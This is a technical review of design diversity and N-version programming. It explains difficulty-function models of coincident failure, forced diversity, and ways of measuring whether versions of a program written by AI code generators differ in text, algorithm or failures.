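# Forcing diversity among AI design generators through specifications, methods and model families

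## Redundant designs and the idea of forcing them to differ

Design diversity is a safety engineering technique in which engineers build the same function two or more times, run the versions in parallel on the same inputs, and compare or vote on the outputs. A mistake in one version then does little harm. Railway signalling, airliner flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems have used the technique for decades, but it stayed niche, partly because every additional design needed its own team. AI models that write code have made additional designs cheap. They also let engineers choose the model, programming language and instructions for each design. It is still unclear whether these choices make the designs fail on different inputs or only make them look different.

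### Why a second copy does not help against a design fault

A memory chip or a pressure sensor fails unpredictably, and when it does, an identical spare next to it is very probably still working. Duplicating the part is therefore a good defence, and computer builders have relied on defences against physical faults since the 1940s.

Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Tolerance of Design Faults*, use the term "design fault" for any mistake that people introduce while specifying, designing or implementing a system. The fault is present from the start, and as Avizienis (1990) wrote in *Software Fault Tolerance*, "Copying software will also copy the dormant software faults." If a program mishandles a certain input, it will do so every time until somebody fixes it, and so will an identical program on another computer.

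Identical copies of a program do not always fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites operating records of Tandem fault-tolerant computers, in which two loosely coupled copies of the same software survived 82% of the failures caused by software. The two machines were not in exactly the same state, so the conditions that triggered a failure often arose on only one of them. This helps with bugs that depend on what else the computer is doing, but not with a wrong formula, which is the same in both copies.

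"Design" here covers more than programs. Processors contain design faults, and the control logic that decides when a valve opens can contain them too. Littlewood and colleagues note that as engineers get better at masking broken parts, flawed designs cause a larger share of hardware failures. But nearly all the measurements of whether diversity works come from code, and they apply to circuits only by analogy.

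A *fault* is a defect in a design, and a *failure* is a wrong output on a particular input. Some systems, such as an emergency shutdown, act only when called on, and engineers call each such occasion a *demand*. They measure the reliability of these systems by the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the system fails on an input drawn from its expected use. A program that mishandles one in 10,000 demands has a PFD of 10⁻⁴, which was the original requirement for the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that 99% confidence in that figure requires about 46,000 consecutive demands without a failure. Showing a PFD ten times lower with the same confidence requires ten times as many.

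If two programs each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Few projects could demonstrate such a low failure rate by testing a single program, which is much of the attraction of diversity.

### N-version programming

In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing in the *Edinburgh Review* about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, argued that the surest check on a computation was to give it to separate and independent computers (then people), and that the check was even stronger if they used different methods. Lardner was making two proposals, separate work and different methods, which have turned out to need separate treatment.

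The modern form began with a project Algirdas Avizienis started at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975. It was first called "redundant programming", but by 1977 Avizienis and Liming Chen were calling it *N-version programming*. They defined it as the independent generation of two or more functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification, the document that sets out what the program must do. Each program is a *version*, a complete implementation of the specification made to run beside other implementations or be compared with them. "Independent" meant that the programmers did not interact. Chen and Avizienis expected this to make identical faults in two versions much rarer, but they called this a conjecture.

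By 1990 the procedure had become strict. Avizienis describes a coordinating team that writes the specification, collects the programmers' questions in writing and decides whether an answer goes to one team or to all. The programming teams never communicate directly. These rules are meant to prevent "fault leaks", which can occur through casual conversations and e-mail, but also through an error in a shared manual or a shared faulty compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code). The specification defines what the program must do but not how, because a hint about the method would push all the teams towards the same solution. The specification is also the one thing all the teams must share, so an ambiguity in it can mislead them all.

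### Following one input through the system

Suppose a program decides whether to shut down a boiler, and the specification requires a shutdown when the pressure reaches 100 bar. Three teams write versions A, B and C. The simplest way to combine them is *majority voting*, in which the system runs all three and uses the output that at least two of them give.

The sensor reports 104 bar. All three versions receive the reading and compute their answers separately. A and B output "shut down". C has a bug in how it smooths recent readings, and outputs "carry on". The voter follows the majority and the boiler shuts down, so C's fault does no harm.

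Now the sensor reports exactly 100 bar. Version A tests whether the pressure is at least 100 and outputs "shut down", which is correct. B and C both test whether it is more than 100 and output "carry on". The voter again counts two against one, so the correct version is outvoted and the boiler keeps running. The voter cannot prevent this, because it compares the outputs with one another and has no access to the right answer.

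In a *1-out-of-2 system*, by contrast, either of two versions can shut the boiler down by itself. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) takes this arrangement as its main case because it was written for the British nuclear industry. At 100 bar, a pair made of A and B works because A orders the shutdown, even though B does not. A pair made of B and C fails because neither version orders it. The system fails to act only when both versions fail on the same input, which engineers call a *coincident failure*. However, a mistaken order from either version also shuts the boiler down, so the arrangement suits machines that have a safe state to fall back on.

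A middle course is to have two versions check each other, with the system stopping or handing over control when they disagree. Comparing two versions can reveal an error but can't show which version is right. When the outputs are numbers, the comparison has to allow a tolerance, because two correct programs may round differently.

At least for safety, a pair is better than a voting triple. If each version fails with probability p, and failures are independent, a 1-out-of-2 system fails with probability p². A voting triple fails when at least two versions do, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01, that is 1 in 10,000 for the pair and about 3 in 10,000 for the triple. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, does a similar calculation for whole programs, pessimistically assuming that all faulty versions share the same fault. If 90% of versions are fault-free, a triple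 has a fault-free majority 97% of the time, and a pair has at least one fault-free member 99% of the time. If only half are fault-free, the figures are 50% and 75%, so voting is no better than running a single version.

The formulas for p assume that versions fail independently. Testers can check this by running two versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs with an *oracle*, a trusted source of correct answers. Each version's list of passes and failures is its *failure vector*. If one version fails 50 of 1,000 tests and another fails 40, the expected number of shared failures under independence is 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2, which is the *independence baseline*. If the two vectors share 30 failures, the second version adds much less protection than its own failure rate suggests.

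How much a second version reduces failures can vary enormously. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, point out that two versions which each fail once in 10,000 demands might make a pair that fails once in ten million, or a pair that still fails once in 10,000. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of Chen and Avizienis's conjecture, in which separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

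### Separate development and forced diversity

Keeping the teams apart lets each choose its own methods, in the hope that ordinary variation between people will lead them to different mistakes. *Forced diversity* means requiring the versions to differ in some chosen respect. For example, one team must write in Pascal and the other in C, or one must sort the data while the other searches it unsorted.

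People often describe both letting teams choose freely and forcing them to differ as ways of making the versions "independent", and Littlewood and Strigini think this causes a lot of confusion. Two teams that choose freely and independently may both pick the textbook algorithm. If a manager gives that algorithm to one team and forbids it to the other, this can't happen, but the teams' choices are no longer independent. Forcing introduces a negative correlation between how the versions are developed, in the hope of lowering the correlation between their failures.

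A manager's decision to seek diversity, such as "use two languages", changes the development process, which changes the program text. The changed text may or may not contain different faults, and different faults may or may not cause failures on different inputs. Safety depends only on the failures, which the manager can influence only through the initial decision. Littlewood and Strigini coined the term "diversity-seeking decision" to distinguish the intention from the result.

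There are arguments against forcing diversity. Most such decisions cost money. Some make a team use an inferior or unfamiliar method, which makes its version less reliable, and the system may lose more from this than it gains from the difference. The benefits of several forced differences may also not add up. If different algorithms already make the two teams' problems as unlike as they can be, requiring different design methods as well adds nothing. However, Popov and colleagues prove that forcing is robust in the worst case when nobody knows in advance how reliable each method will be in a given project. This is a reason to prefer forcing in that situation, but it doesn't help a team choose which difference to force.

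Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2000 that statistical evidence on particular decisions was lacking, and that getting it would require producing many versions under controlled conditions "at great expense". They added that a result for one system might not hold for another.

### What changes when an AI model writes the versions

Language models have removed most of the expense of writing the code for multiple versions of a program. The two large experiments with human programmers had 27 and 20 versions. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, requested 100 programs for every combination of settings they tried, or up to 2,000 from each of 14 models. Powell and colleagues cite a real fault-tolerant system in which diversity added 42% to 71% to the cost of the work from functional specification to system test. Some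 of that cost remains, because people still have to test and maintain each version and supply the computers to run it.

With AI generators, there are also no longer separate teams of programmers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as replacing team independence with settings that the maker controls. A *generator* is the AI system that produces a version, and it consists of a model together with its prompt, its sampling settings and any agent software around it. Two separate sessions with the same generator exchange no messages, so they automatically meet the old isolation rules. But the same trained model writes both versions, which is closer to one programmer writing the program twice, with no memory of the first attempt, than to two programmers working apart. Separation,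 which Littlewood and Strigini regarded as the most basic precaution, probably contributes much less diversity here, so more of it has to come from forcing the versions to differ.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) compares its experiment with Knight and Leveson's. Knight and Leveson used students at two universities who were not allowed to communicate. Ron and colleagues used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and sought independence by varying the vendor, model lineage and language. In both experiments, a shared specification threatened independence. The students' shared university curriculum was a further threat, as was the AI models' shared background, since they have much of their training text in common and some descend from common ancestors.

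A *lever* is anything the maker can deliberately vary between versions in the hope that they will fail differently. The main ones are these:

| Lever | What the maker varies | What this should change |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | The developer or base model behind the version | Mistakes and habits that come from training |
| Harness | The agent software, such as Claude Code or Codex, through which the model reads files, runs tools and writes code | How the generator tests and repairs its own work |
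| Prompt | The instructions that accompany the specification | The approach the model starts from and the cases it considers |
| Temperature | The amount of randomness in the model's choice of each next piece of text | How far repeated runs depart from the model's most likely answer |
| Programming language | For example Python, Rust or Pascal | Coding slips, and to some extent the way of approaching the problem |
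| Compiler | The tool that turns source code into machine code | Errors that the compiler itself introduces |
| Algorithm | The method of calculation | Which inputs are hard to handle correctly |
| Specification | Its wording or notation, or the properties it requires | Misreadings and gaps in the requirements |

The right-hand column lists hoped-for effects. Those for languages, compilers, algorithms and specifications are old ideas, and Littlewood and Strigini discuss all four. Their list has no exact counterpart to the model and its settings. The closest item is deliberately choosing different kinds of people for different teams, which they called appealing but unproven.

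Littlewood and Strigini also order the ways of forcing diversity by the stage at which a mistake enters. Diversity at an early stage tends to help at later ones too. A different algorithm usually leads to different code, which is less likely to trigger the same compiler bug, but a second compiler does not help if both versions rest on the same misreading of the specification. This seems to favour forcing diversity early, though they warn that similarities can reappear later, when two quite different designs rely on the same routine or processor. They advise looking for such overlaps explicitly, however different the designs appear.

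## Why separately made versions fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. A year before that experiment appeared, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee at NASA's Langley Research Center had published a mathematical reason to expect this. Programmers who never talk to each other can make coinciding mistakes just because some inputs are harder to get right than others.

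*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of flight control software. Inputs during a landing in severe wind shear are harder to program for than inputs during level flight in perfect conditions. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely than usual to fail too.

### Two versions from one process

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat writing a program as a random draw. A process (the specification, the people, the tools) could produce many programs, some more likely than others, and the project gets one of them. For each input x, the *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn from this process fails on x. Even an input that looks easy has a difficulty of 0.5 if half of all programmers would get it wrong. Any particular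 program either always fails on x or never does, and the probability comes from not knowing which program the project will get.

Let E[·] mean the average over inputs, with each input weighted by how often it turns up in use. The average PFD of a version is then E[θ]. Now draw two versions separately. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the draws are independent. Averaging over the inputs gives the chance that the pair fails together:

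P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. E[θ]², the product of the two PFDs, is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. A variance is never negative, so on average two versions from one process fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two probabilities are equal only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

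They compare this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But the chance of two tails is ½(0.4²) + ½(0.6²) = 0.26, slightly more than 0.25, although neither coin affects the other.

Littlewood uses the model to separate three things that engineers had been calling "independence". The first is that the teams work independently. The second is that their versions fail independently on any given input, meaning that once we know the input, one version's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The third is that the versions fail independently on an unknown future input, which is the case that matters for safety. The model assumes the first two, but the third still doesn't hold. Stricter isolation between the teams can't fix this,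 because the model already assumes perfect isolation.

The effect can be large even when no input is very difficult. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical population of programs in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most one in ten fails on any other input. The average PFD is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If failures were independent, majority voting among five versions would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Because difficulty varies between inputs, reaching that level takes seventeen versions. On inputs whose difficulty is above 0.5, adding versions makes the vote more likely to give the wrong answer, because most versions fail there.

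Some inputs are difficult because of the structure of the task. Suppose a program must order a shutdown if the pressure, temperature or coolant level is out of range. A bug that wrongly reports one of these as out of range affects the output only when all three are in range, because otherwise "shut down" is already the correct output. Different bugs of this kind can therefore cause failures on the same inputs. Bishop calls this error masking. It explained clusters of coincident failures that known shared faults could not account for in reactor protection programs from an experiment with teams in England, Norway and Finland.

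The difficulty function gives the size of the effect. Suppose bugs can show on only a fraction P of inputs, and each version fails on those inputs with probability q. Each version's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then Pq. Both versions fail together with probability Pq², which is 1/P times the (Pq)² expected if their failures were independent. If bugs can show on only one input in a hundred, coincident failures are a hundred times as frequent as they would be under independence, even if the two bugs have nothing in common.

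### Two versions from different processes

Forced diversity gives each version a process of its own. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If processes A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, two separately drawn versions both fail on input x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

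P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance is now a covariance, which can be negative. A variance can't be negative because it averages squares, but a covariance averages the product of two deviations, that of θ_A(x) from its mean and that of θ_B(x) from its mean. This product is negative for inputs that are unusually hard for A and unusually easy for B. If the negative products outweigh the positive ones, the pair fails together less often than independent versions would.

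A small example with ten equally likely inputs and three processes shows the range of results. All three processes have an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05, but their failures fall on different inputs.

| Process | Difficulty of input 1 | Difficulty of input 2 | Difficulty of inputs 3 to 10 | Average PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
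| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |

To get the joint failure rate of a pair, multiply the two difficulties on each input, add up the products and divide by ten.

| Pair | Calculation | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | (0.5 × 0.5) / 10 | 0.025 |
| B with B | (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.0125 |
| A with B | (0.5 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.0125 |
| A with C | 0 | 0 |
| Independent failures | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.0025 |

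Tests that measured only the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) could not tell these processes apart, yet the failure rates of the pairs range from zero to ten times what independence would predict. Each A or C version has an even chance of containing a fault, but an AC pair never fails. Salako and Strigini (2013) show in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that a pair never fails if and only if, on every input, at least one of the two processes has zero difficulty.

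The AB pair is twice as good as AA but no better than BB, so a maker who already uses process B gains nothing by forcing one version to use A. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) helps explain why. They studied a reactor protection system with software in only one of its two channels. Engineers could estimate how often the hardware failed on each type of demand, but for the software they had only an overall PFD. In the worst case, all the software's failures fall on the demands where the other channel is weakest. The joint failure rate therefore cannot exceed one version's PFD times the other's highest difficulty. For A and B that is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so this pair is already as bad as it could be. Bishop and colleagues also cite Littlewood and Miller's more encouraging result that if all inputs are equally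 difficult for even one of the two processes, the covariance is zero and the versions fail independently.

It is unclear how often the covariance is negative in practice. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real application. Littlewood and Miller had found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the 2001 review calls rather contrived. Bishop describes a simple way for negative covariance to arise. In the reactor programs, some faults in one version could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, while faults in another version's matching function could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so these two kinds of fault could never make both versions fail on the same input.

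All these figures are averages over the pairs a process might produce. In the example, a quarter of AA pairs fail every time input 1 occurs and have a PFD of 0.1, while the rest never fail, so no pair has the average PFD of 0.025. An average can also understate the benefit of a second version. Littlewood and colleagues imagine one that only halves the average PFD but reduces the PFD an engineer can claim with 99% confidence by a factor of ten. This could happen if the better versions all shared one small fault while the extra faults of the worse versions were scattered.

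### When a mixed pair is worse

A mixed pair, with one version from each process, has one general guarantee. The square of a difference is never negative, so

E[(θ_A − θ_B)²] = E[θ_A²] − 2E[θ_A θ_B] + E[θ_B²] ≥ 0

and rearranging gives

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²])

The right side is the average of the joint failure rates of AA and BB. A mixed pair's rate is never higher than this average, so it is never the worst of the three choices. In the example, the average is 0.01875 and the mixed pair's rate is 0.0125. The inequality is most useful to a maker who has no idea which process is better. Picking one process at random and using it for both versions gives the average rate, and mixing does at least as well.

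But a mixed pair can still fail together more often than the better same-process pair. For example, a process D with difficulty 0.3 on input 1 and 0.2 on input 2 also has an average PFD of 0.05. A DD pair fails together with probability (0.09 + 0.04) / 10 = 0.013. Replacing one D version with an A version raises this to (0.5 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.015, because A's failures are all on input 1, where D is also more likely to fail.

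This example also contradicts the claim by Littlewood and colleagues, in their 2001 review, that if the versions are equally reliable, a forced pair will always be more reliable than a pair from one process. A and D versions are equally reliable, but the forced pair is less reliable than DD. Littlewood and Miller's proof requires a stronger condition, which they call indifference, that the same-process *pairs* are equally reliable. The average on the right of the inequality is then the failure rate shared by AA and BB, and the mixed pair's failure rate can't exceed it.

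When the versions are not equally reliable, mixing processes can help or hurt. If B fails half as often as A on every input, a mixed pair fails together twice as often as BB, so the maker should use B twice. But two less reliable processes can also make a better pair than BB. If the 0.5 in processes A and C is raised to 0.8, their versions have a PFD of 0.08, well above B's 0.05, yet an AC pair still never fails, while BB fails once in 80 inputs.

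The guarantee also applies only to pairs in which one correct version is enough. For larger systems of this kind, Littlewood and Miller found that, other things being equal, it is best to use every available method and spread the versions across them as evenly as possible. With five versions and methods A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no such rule for majority voting among three versions, where forcing diversity can do harm. Suppose that, out of ten equally likely inputs, every version from process X fails on inputs 1 and 2, every version from Y fails on 2 and 3, and every version from Z fails on 1 and 3. Each version has a PFD of 0.2. A 1-out-of-2 pair of X and Y fails only on input 2, which halves the PFD to 0.1. But a majority vote among X, Y and Z fails on all three inputs, because two versions are wrong on each, so its PFD is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for three versions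 from X.

### Influences that reach both versions

Both models assume completely separate draws. Real projects often include events during development that affect both versions, such as a correction to the specification, a shared set of tests, or a deadline that the client moves. Salako and Strigini call these events common influences and add them to the model as random variables. The joint failure rate then gains another covariance term, which depends on whether the events make both versions more likely to fail on the same input or make one more likely to fail and the other less likely.

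Suppose one of two compilers makes any program fail on a certain input, and the other handles that input correctly. If a manager picks one compiler at random for both versions, both fail on that input with probability ½. Picking at random separately for each version lowers this to ¼, and randomly assigning a different compiler to each version lowers it to zero. Each version alone fails on that input with probability ½ under all three policies, so the reduction in joint failures comes entirely from how the manager coordinates the choices.

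Salako and Strigini proved three conditions under which a change can only help, or at worst make no difference, on average:

- If the two processes are identical, replace something random that both versions share with a separate draw of the same thing for each. Separately generated test sets, for example, are better than one shared set.
- If the processes differ, do the same whenever the shared influence makes failure more likely, or less likely, for both versions at once. A shorter deadline probably does this.
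- If two versions from process A make as good a pair as two versions from process B, use one of each. This is Littlewood and Miller's indifference result, and Salako and Strigini showed that it survives common influences.

Everything else has to stay the same, which is hard to arrange. Dropping a shared test set instead of replacing it with two separate ones leaves the versions untested and less reliable, so the pair may be worse overall. Salako and Strigini also warn that if none of these conditions is met, forcing diversity is not guaranteed to give a better result than using two versions from the same process.

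### What this means for AI generators

For software written by AI, a process is one generator writing in one programming language, and each run is a draw. Separate runs satisfy the assumption of separate draws even though they share the same training. Salako and Strigini make the same point about human teams who went to similar schools and read the same textbooks. The model represents shared blind spots as very difficult inputs, and separately made versions tend to fail on those inputs together.

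For mixing to help, a lever has to move difficulty from some inputs to others, making some of the first configuration's bad inputs easier even if it makes others harder. If changing the prompt alters the variable names and leaves θ as it was, the mixed pair is no better than two runs of the old prompt. If switching to a newer model makes every input easier by the same proportion, the best pair is two versions from the newer model. A setting can also help without any mixing if it spreads the same amount of failure over more inputs, which is why BB is better than AA in the example.

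Littlewood and colleagues thought the difficulty function practically impossible to estimate in a new project, because that would take many separately written programs. Almeida and colleagues had large populations of AI-written programs, so they could run every program on the same tests and count how many failed each test. They believe they are the first to apply these models to such populations. But with a hundred programs per configuration, they could detect only fairly large difficulties. If an input has a difficulty of 0.001, there is a 90% chance that none of the hundred programs will fail on it.

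Testing every combination of levers is a bigger problem. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of two programming languages and two testing methods, which make four possible processes. Knowing separately how the languages differ and how the testing methods differ is not enough to work out which two processes pair best.

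## Differences in text, in algorithm and in failures

When a maker changes a lever, the program's text is the first thing to visibly change, but differences in text are a poor guide to differences in failures. The three functions below all decide whether a year from 1600 to 2399 is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400.

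Version A tests for divisibility by 4:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Version B counts forward from 1600 in steps of four:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    candidate = 1600
    while candidate < year:
        candidate += 4
    return candidate == year
```

Version C is A with one more condition:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
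```

A and B have little text in common and use different methods, but both omit the rule about centuries. Both wrongly accept 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300, so B gives no protection against A's fault. C looks almost the same as A, but it gets those six years right and wrongly rejects 1600 and 2000, so A and C never fail on the same year.

*Surface diversity* means differences in text or structure that leave the underlying solution unchanged, such as renaming `year` to `y`. *Semantic diversity* means differences in the algorithm, the reasoning or the reading of the specification. *Failure diversity* means differences in the inputs on which versions fail, and it is the kind that redundancy needs. A and B have semantic diversity but no failure diversity. Researchers who study AI models' mathematical answers draw a similar line between wording and method, for instance in *Are We Measuring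 Strategy or Phrasing?*

### Comparing text and structure

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, introduced a similarity score of that name for grading AI-written code against a reference program. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × token match + β × weighted token match + γ × tree match + δ × data-flow match

- The token match is BLEU, a score from machine translation. It measures how many short runs of tokens (names, keywords and symbols) the two programs share.
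- The weighted token match looks at single tokens and gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens.
- For the tree match, a parser turns each program into a syntax tree, which records how its statements and expressions nest. The names at the ends of the branches are dropped. The score is the share of the reference program's subtrees that also occur in the other program.
- The data-flow match does the same with a graph of which variables each value comes from, after replacing the variable names with neutral labels.

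Renaming affects only the two token scores in CodeBLEU. In an example from Ren and colleagues, two programs differ only in the name of a local variable. The token match is 75.7 out of 100 and the weighted token match is 76.5, while the tree and data-flow matches are both 100. With equal weights, the CodeBLEU score is 88. Nogueira and colleagues, who use CodeBLEU to compare AI-written versions, give the token scores a weight of 0.1 each and the other two 0.4 each, which would raise the score in this example to 95.

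CodeBLEU's tree and data-flow scores ignore changes in names, but restructuring can lower them even when the calculation stays the same. If one program ends with `return a + b` and the other first stores the sum in a variable called `total`, the second has an extra assignment in its tree and an extra step in its data flow.

It can also miss a difference that matters. In another of Ren and colleagues' examples, two functions meant to compute the mean of an array differ only in their last line, where one returns `y` and the other `x`. One is wrong, but the token match is 95.5 and the tree match is 100, and only the data-flow part reflects the change.

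Nogueira and colleagues compared only versions in the same language, because the token scores mean little across languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.58 for C++ and 0.41 for Python. The gap came mainly from the token scores, while the two languages' tree and data-flow scores were closer. Python offers more ways to write the same thing, so its versions looked more diverse but did not necessarily work differently.

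### Counting algorithms

Two programs can have different syntax trees and still use the same algorithm, so some researchers ask an AI model to judge. Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, gave pairs of programs to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, which first explained how each program works and then judged whether the two use similar logic. To group the solutions to a problem, the researchers picked one at random, compared it with all the others and grouped it with those judged similar. They repeated this with the remaining solutions until none were left. Each group counts as one algorithm.

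Simply counting the groups would favour whoever supplied more solutions. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate how many algorithms to expect in a random sample of K solutions out of N. If group m contains s_m solutions, this number is

DA@K = Σ [1 − C(N − s_m, K) / C(N, K)]

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from N. The fraction is the probability that the sample misses group m entirely. A second measure, the effective number of algorithms, takes account of how evenly the solutions are spread:

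EA = exp(−Σ p_m ln p_m)

where p_m is the share of solutions in group m. Suppose 97 of 100 solutions use one algorithm and 3 use another. A sample of 25 contains 1.58 algorithms on average, and EA is only 1.14. If the solutions are split 50–50, both figures are 2 or very nearly 2. EA is the more relevant one for a maker who will generate only two or three versions, because a rare second algorithm will probably not turn up among them.

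Lee and colleagues applied these measures to problems from two programming contest sites, AtCoder and Codeforces. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from each open model and 20 from each GPT model, and kept only the correct ones. People's solutions were more varied than the models' in every group of problems. The table gives EA for the human solutions and two of the models.

| Problems | People | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | GPT-4o |
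|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder, introductory | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| AtCoder, interview level | 2.82 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| Codeforces, introductory | 2.31 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Codeforces, interview level | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1.35 |

GPT-4o solved more problems than DeepSeek-Coder but with less variety. Part of the difference in variety may come from GPT-4o's smaller samples, which tend to make EA too low. Sample size can't explain the gap between people and models on Codeforces, though, because there were only about 18 human solutions per problem.

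Pooling the solutions of three models from different developers raised EA from 1.72, for the best single model, to 1.92 on the introductory Codeforces problems, but only from 1.55 to 1.56 on the AtCoder ones. Raising the temperature also increased variety among DeepSeek-Coder's correct solutions, but at 1.4 the model produced too few correct solutions to the Codeforces problems.

The judge is the weak point of this method. Lee and colleagues showed 60 of its decisions to computer science graduate students. The students accepted 91% of the decisions on pairs of programs with similar text, but 72% on pairs with very different text. They also barely agreed with one another on the very different pairs. People disagree, for example, about whether breadth-first and depth-first search are the same way of exploring a graph.

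One of the judge's mistakes matters for redundancy. The task was to count the possible three-digit passwords when each digit ranges from 1 to N. One program calculated N³, and the other generated every password and counted them. The judge called the programs similar because both count the combinations. But when N is large, the second may run out of time or memory, while the first still finishes instantly.

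*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 1,000 contest problems and 24 models. It replaced the yes-or-no judge with a graded measure of similarity between programs. A trained model turns each program into a list of numbers, and programs with similar lists count as similar. The *Vendi score* converts the pairwise similarities into an effective number of different solutions. Its formula has the same form as EA, with the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix in place of the group shares. The score ranges from 1, when all the solutions are alike, to the total number of solutions, when none resemble each other.

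The human solutions scored 14.3 for variety on average. The most varied model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 4.8, even though it supplied 50 attempts per problem, about twice the number of human solutions. Jangra and Muresan then had another model, Gemma-4-31b, write solutions one after another, each time asking for one that differed from those it had already written. With 25 solutions from each side, the model reached 70.5% of the human score. This method also gave more variety (8.8) than pooling ordinary solutions from all 24 models (6.7).

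The absolute numbers depend heavily on the measure. Lee and colleagues found two or three algorithms per problem among human solutions, while Jangra and Muresan's score is about 14 for similar contest problems. The newer similarity measure is also imprecise. Given one pair of programs that a panel of six large models classified as similar and one that it classified as different, the measure ranks the two pairs correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Jangra and Muresan also labelled each program with its general approach, technique and data structure. Of 7,623 pairs that AI judges had selected as different, 675 received identical labels. Comparisons between generators on the same scale are therefore more trustworthy than any count of algorithms.

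Other measures from 2026 don't rely on a model's judgment, but they apply to fewer tasks. According to Jangra and Muresan's review, Zhang and Lu compare the intermediate states of running programs, which works only if a problem has intermediate steps that can be lined up. Narula and colleagues look for syntax patterns they defined by hand for each task, so they cover only 11 tasks.

Lee and colleagues, like Jangra and Muresan, measured variety among correct solutions. These passed all the tests, so there were no failures to compare. A generator that can solve a problem correctly in five ways could still make the same mistake in all five whenever it misreads the specification.

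### Counting different outputs

Comparing programs by their outputs avoids having to decide what counts as the same algorithm. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the goal from 108 contest problems, leaving a description of the input, an example and a function name. The model could write any function that processed such data. For each task, they generated 32 programs and ran them on the same inputs. They counted a program as valid if it always finished without an error and returned something, and two valid programs as equivalent if their outputs matched on all those inputs.

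The simplest form of their measure, *effective semantic diversity*, is the number of different output lists among the valid programs, divided by the number of programs generated. If 20 of the 32 programs run and produce 12 different lists, the score is 12/32, or 0.375. Broken programs lower the score, whereas a text measure would give 32 different pieces of gibberish a high score.

Measures of syntactic and semantic diversity can rank generators in opposite orders. Shypula and colleagues compared models that started from the same base model but differed in their further training. One group was trained to imitate example answers, and the other was also trained by reinforcement to produce answers that people prefer. The second group's programs were 2.4 standard deviations less varied in syntax but scored 2.5 standard deviations higher on effective semantic diversity, because more of them ran.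 Among the programs that ran, models trained on preferences produced more repeats.

These results do not carry over directly to redundant versions. Shypula and colleagues' tasks have no right answer, so different outputs are desirable. When every version implements the same specification, all correct versions give the same outputs, so a difference means that at least one version is wrong. Their method would count two correct sorting programs as equivalent even if they used completely different algorithms. It also does not distinguish between sharing a failure and sharing a wrong answer. If the right answer is 7 and two versions return 5 and 9, their outputs differ, but both have failed on the same input.

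### Measuring shared failures

The remaining measures start from the versions' failure vectors. Suppose two versions each fail 5 of 30 tests and share 4 of those failures. Write T for the number of tests, F₁ and F₂ for the two failure counts, and O for the observed number of shared failures. The independence baseline is

E = F₁F₂ / T = 5 × 5 / 30 = 0.83

so these versions share almost five times as many failures as independence predicts.

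The *correlation of the failure vectors*, φ, puts this on a scale that does not depend on the number of tests:

φ = (T × O − F₁F₂) / √[F₁(T − F₁) F₂(T − F₂)]

The measure is 1 if the versions fail exactly the same tests, 0 if they share as many failures as expected if they failed independently, and negative if they share fewer. Here it is (30 × 4 − 25) / 125 = 0.76.

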